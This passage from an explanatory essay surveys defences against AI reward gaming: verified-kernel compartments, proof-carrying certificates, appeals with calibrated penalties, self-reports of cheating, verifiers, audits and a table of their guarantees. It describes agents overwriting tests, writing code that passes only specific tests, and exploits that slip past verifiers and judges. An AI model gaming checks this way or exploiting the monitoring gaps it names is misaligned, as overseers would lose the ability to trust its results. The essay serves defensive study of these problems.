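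The proofs still assume that the hardware works as described and that seL4's assembly code is correct. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports about 600 lines of such code.

A verified kernel can prevent one kind of gaming, in which an agent overwrites its tests. seL4's security proofs show that a program cannot change data without permission. A developer could therefore run the agent in one compartment and keep the tests and the score in another, to which the agent has no write access. The agent could still write code that works only on those tests.

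Verifying the software that runs a model also leaves the model itself unverified. Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to prove that this software carries out a language model's calculations correctly. If the model has learned to game its reward, the verified software will still run the calculations that produce that behaviour.

### Demanding a certificate with each output

Developers can check a model's outputs without proving anything about the model itself. Proof-carrying code, which G. C. Necula introduced in 1997, does this for programs, and the same idea works for other outputs if someone can write a specification for them.

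Requiring the agent to attach a proof avoids the limits on judging all programs, because the checker never has to predict what the model will do. The sorting agent, for example, would have to prove that each program sorts every list correctly. If M halts after 5,000,000 steps, the agent's program for task 5,000,000 only returns the expected test outputs. No proof exists that this program sorts every list, so a sound checker will reject whatever the agent attaches. The gatekeeper can refuse the program without finding out whether M halts.

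When a program must come with a proof of safety to be accepted, the halting problem still matters because some safe programs will be rejected for lack of a proof. Pérez-Acle's results imply that any such requirement excludes infinitely many safe programs.

The need to find a proof can also change how a model has to write a program. *P³* (2026) describes two programs that compute the same value, one of which is much harder to prove correct because its proof needs a more general invariant. A model that writes that program first must either find the invariant or start again. *P³* therefore plans the program and its proof together.

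Certificates also take time. Hasan suggests cryptographic proofs that the recipient can check very quickly, but somebody still has to produce them.

Many tasks, such as giving useful advice, have no specification. Developers can still certify the steps that follow the model's answer. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes the model's output as given and certifies the calculations that use it. If a model reads an invoice for £910 as £190, such a certificate could show that the program correctly added £190 to the total, but it would not reveal the misreading.

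Even when a specification exists, it may be weak, and harm can build up over many outputs that each meet it. For example, a rule that no payment may exceed £100 allows a thousand payments of £100 unless the certificate also covers the running total.

### Giving a system less reason to game

When nobody can specify a task well enough to prove anything useful, developers can still make gaming less likely. They can narrow the task. An agent that only has to fix one function does not need internet access, and without it the agent cannot search for a published solution. They can also optimise less, for example by deploying the first policy that meets the requirements instead of the highest-scoring one. Both methods mean accepting a system that is less capable or performs less well.

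Some proposals borrow ideas from courts, such as the right to appeal. Suppose a training task needs a file that the developer forgot to supply. The model can't do the task honestly, so training can reinforce only cheating. If the model could appeal, it would have a legitimate alternative, and the developer would learn about the mistake. The appeal should include evidence that is easy to check, such as the path of the missing file.

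A model might appeal whenever a task is difficult. To discourage exaggerated appeals, the developer can ask the model how likely its appeal is to succeed, and penalise it by the square of the difference between its estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an appeal has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.73 when the model states 90 percent and 0.09 when it states 10 percent. The model could avoid the penalty by never appealing, so the developer also has to ask for estimates on randomly chosen tasks where it did not appeal.

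After a task, the developer can also ask the model to report any cheating, and reward an accurate report regardless of the task score. This reward must not reinforce the earlier work on the task, or the model may learn to cheat so that it has something to report. A separate verifier looks for cheating and keeps a record of earlier exploits. When the verifier disagrees with the model's report, a more thorough judge examines the case, and a person decides the hardest cases.

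The most worrying cases are those where the model and the verifier both report no problem, because a successful exploit would look the same. Random audits of these cases are therefore essential, and they can also help correct training. But the judges may all miss the same problems, and nobody checks the final judge. Some cases are also unclear because the developers never decided what behaviour they wanted.

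All these measures can lower the risk of gaming, but they prove nothing about what the system will do. The guarantees in the table below also depend on a sound checker and an accurate description of the system.

| Option | Guarantee | Cost | Lost usefulness | Remaining exposure to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse what has no certificate | Nothing that runs breaks the written rule | Designing a sound check | Good programs that the check does not recognise | Anything the rule leaves out |
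| Limit the run to T steps | The rule holds for T steps on the inputs tried | Up to about T steps of checking for each program and input | Work that takes longer than T | Untried inputs, and shortcuts that fit within the limit |
| Build from proved parts | Every system built this way has the proved property | Long proofs that need updating when the design changes | Designs that need other parts | Anything the property does not cover |
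| Demand a certificate with each output | Every accepted output meets its specification | Finding a proof each time and waiting for the check | Good outputs without a proof, and tasks without a specification | Weak specifications, and harm that builds up over many outputs |
| Reduce the reason to game | None | Audits, appeals and extra judges | Some capability and performance | Every kind of gaming, though it should happen less often |
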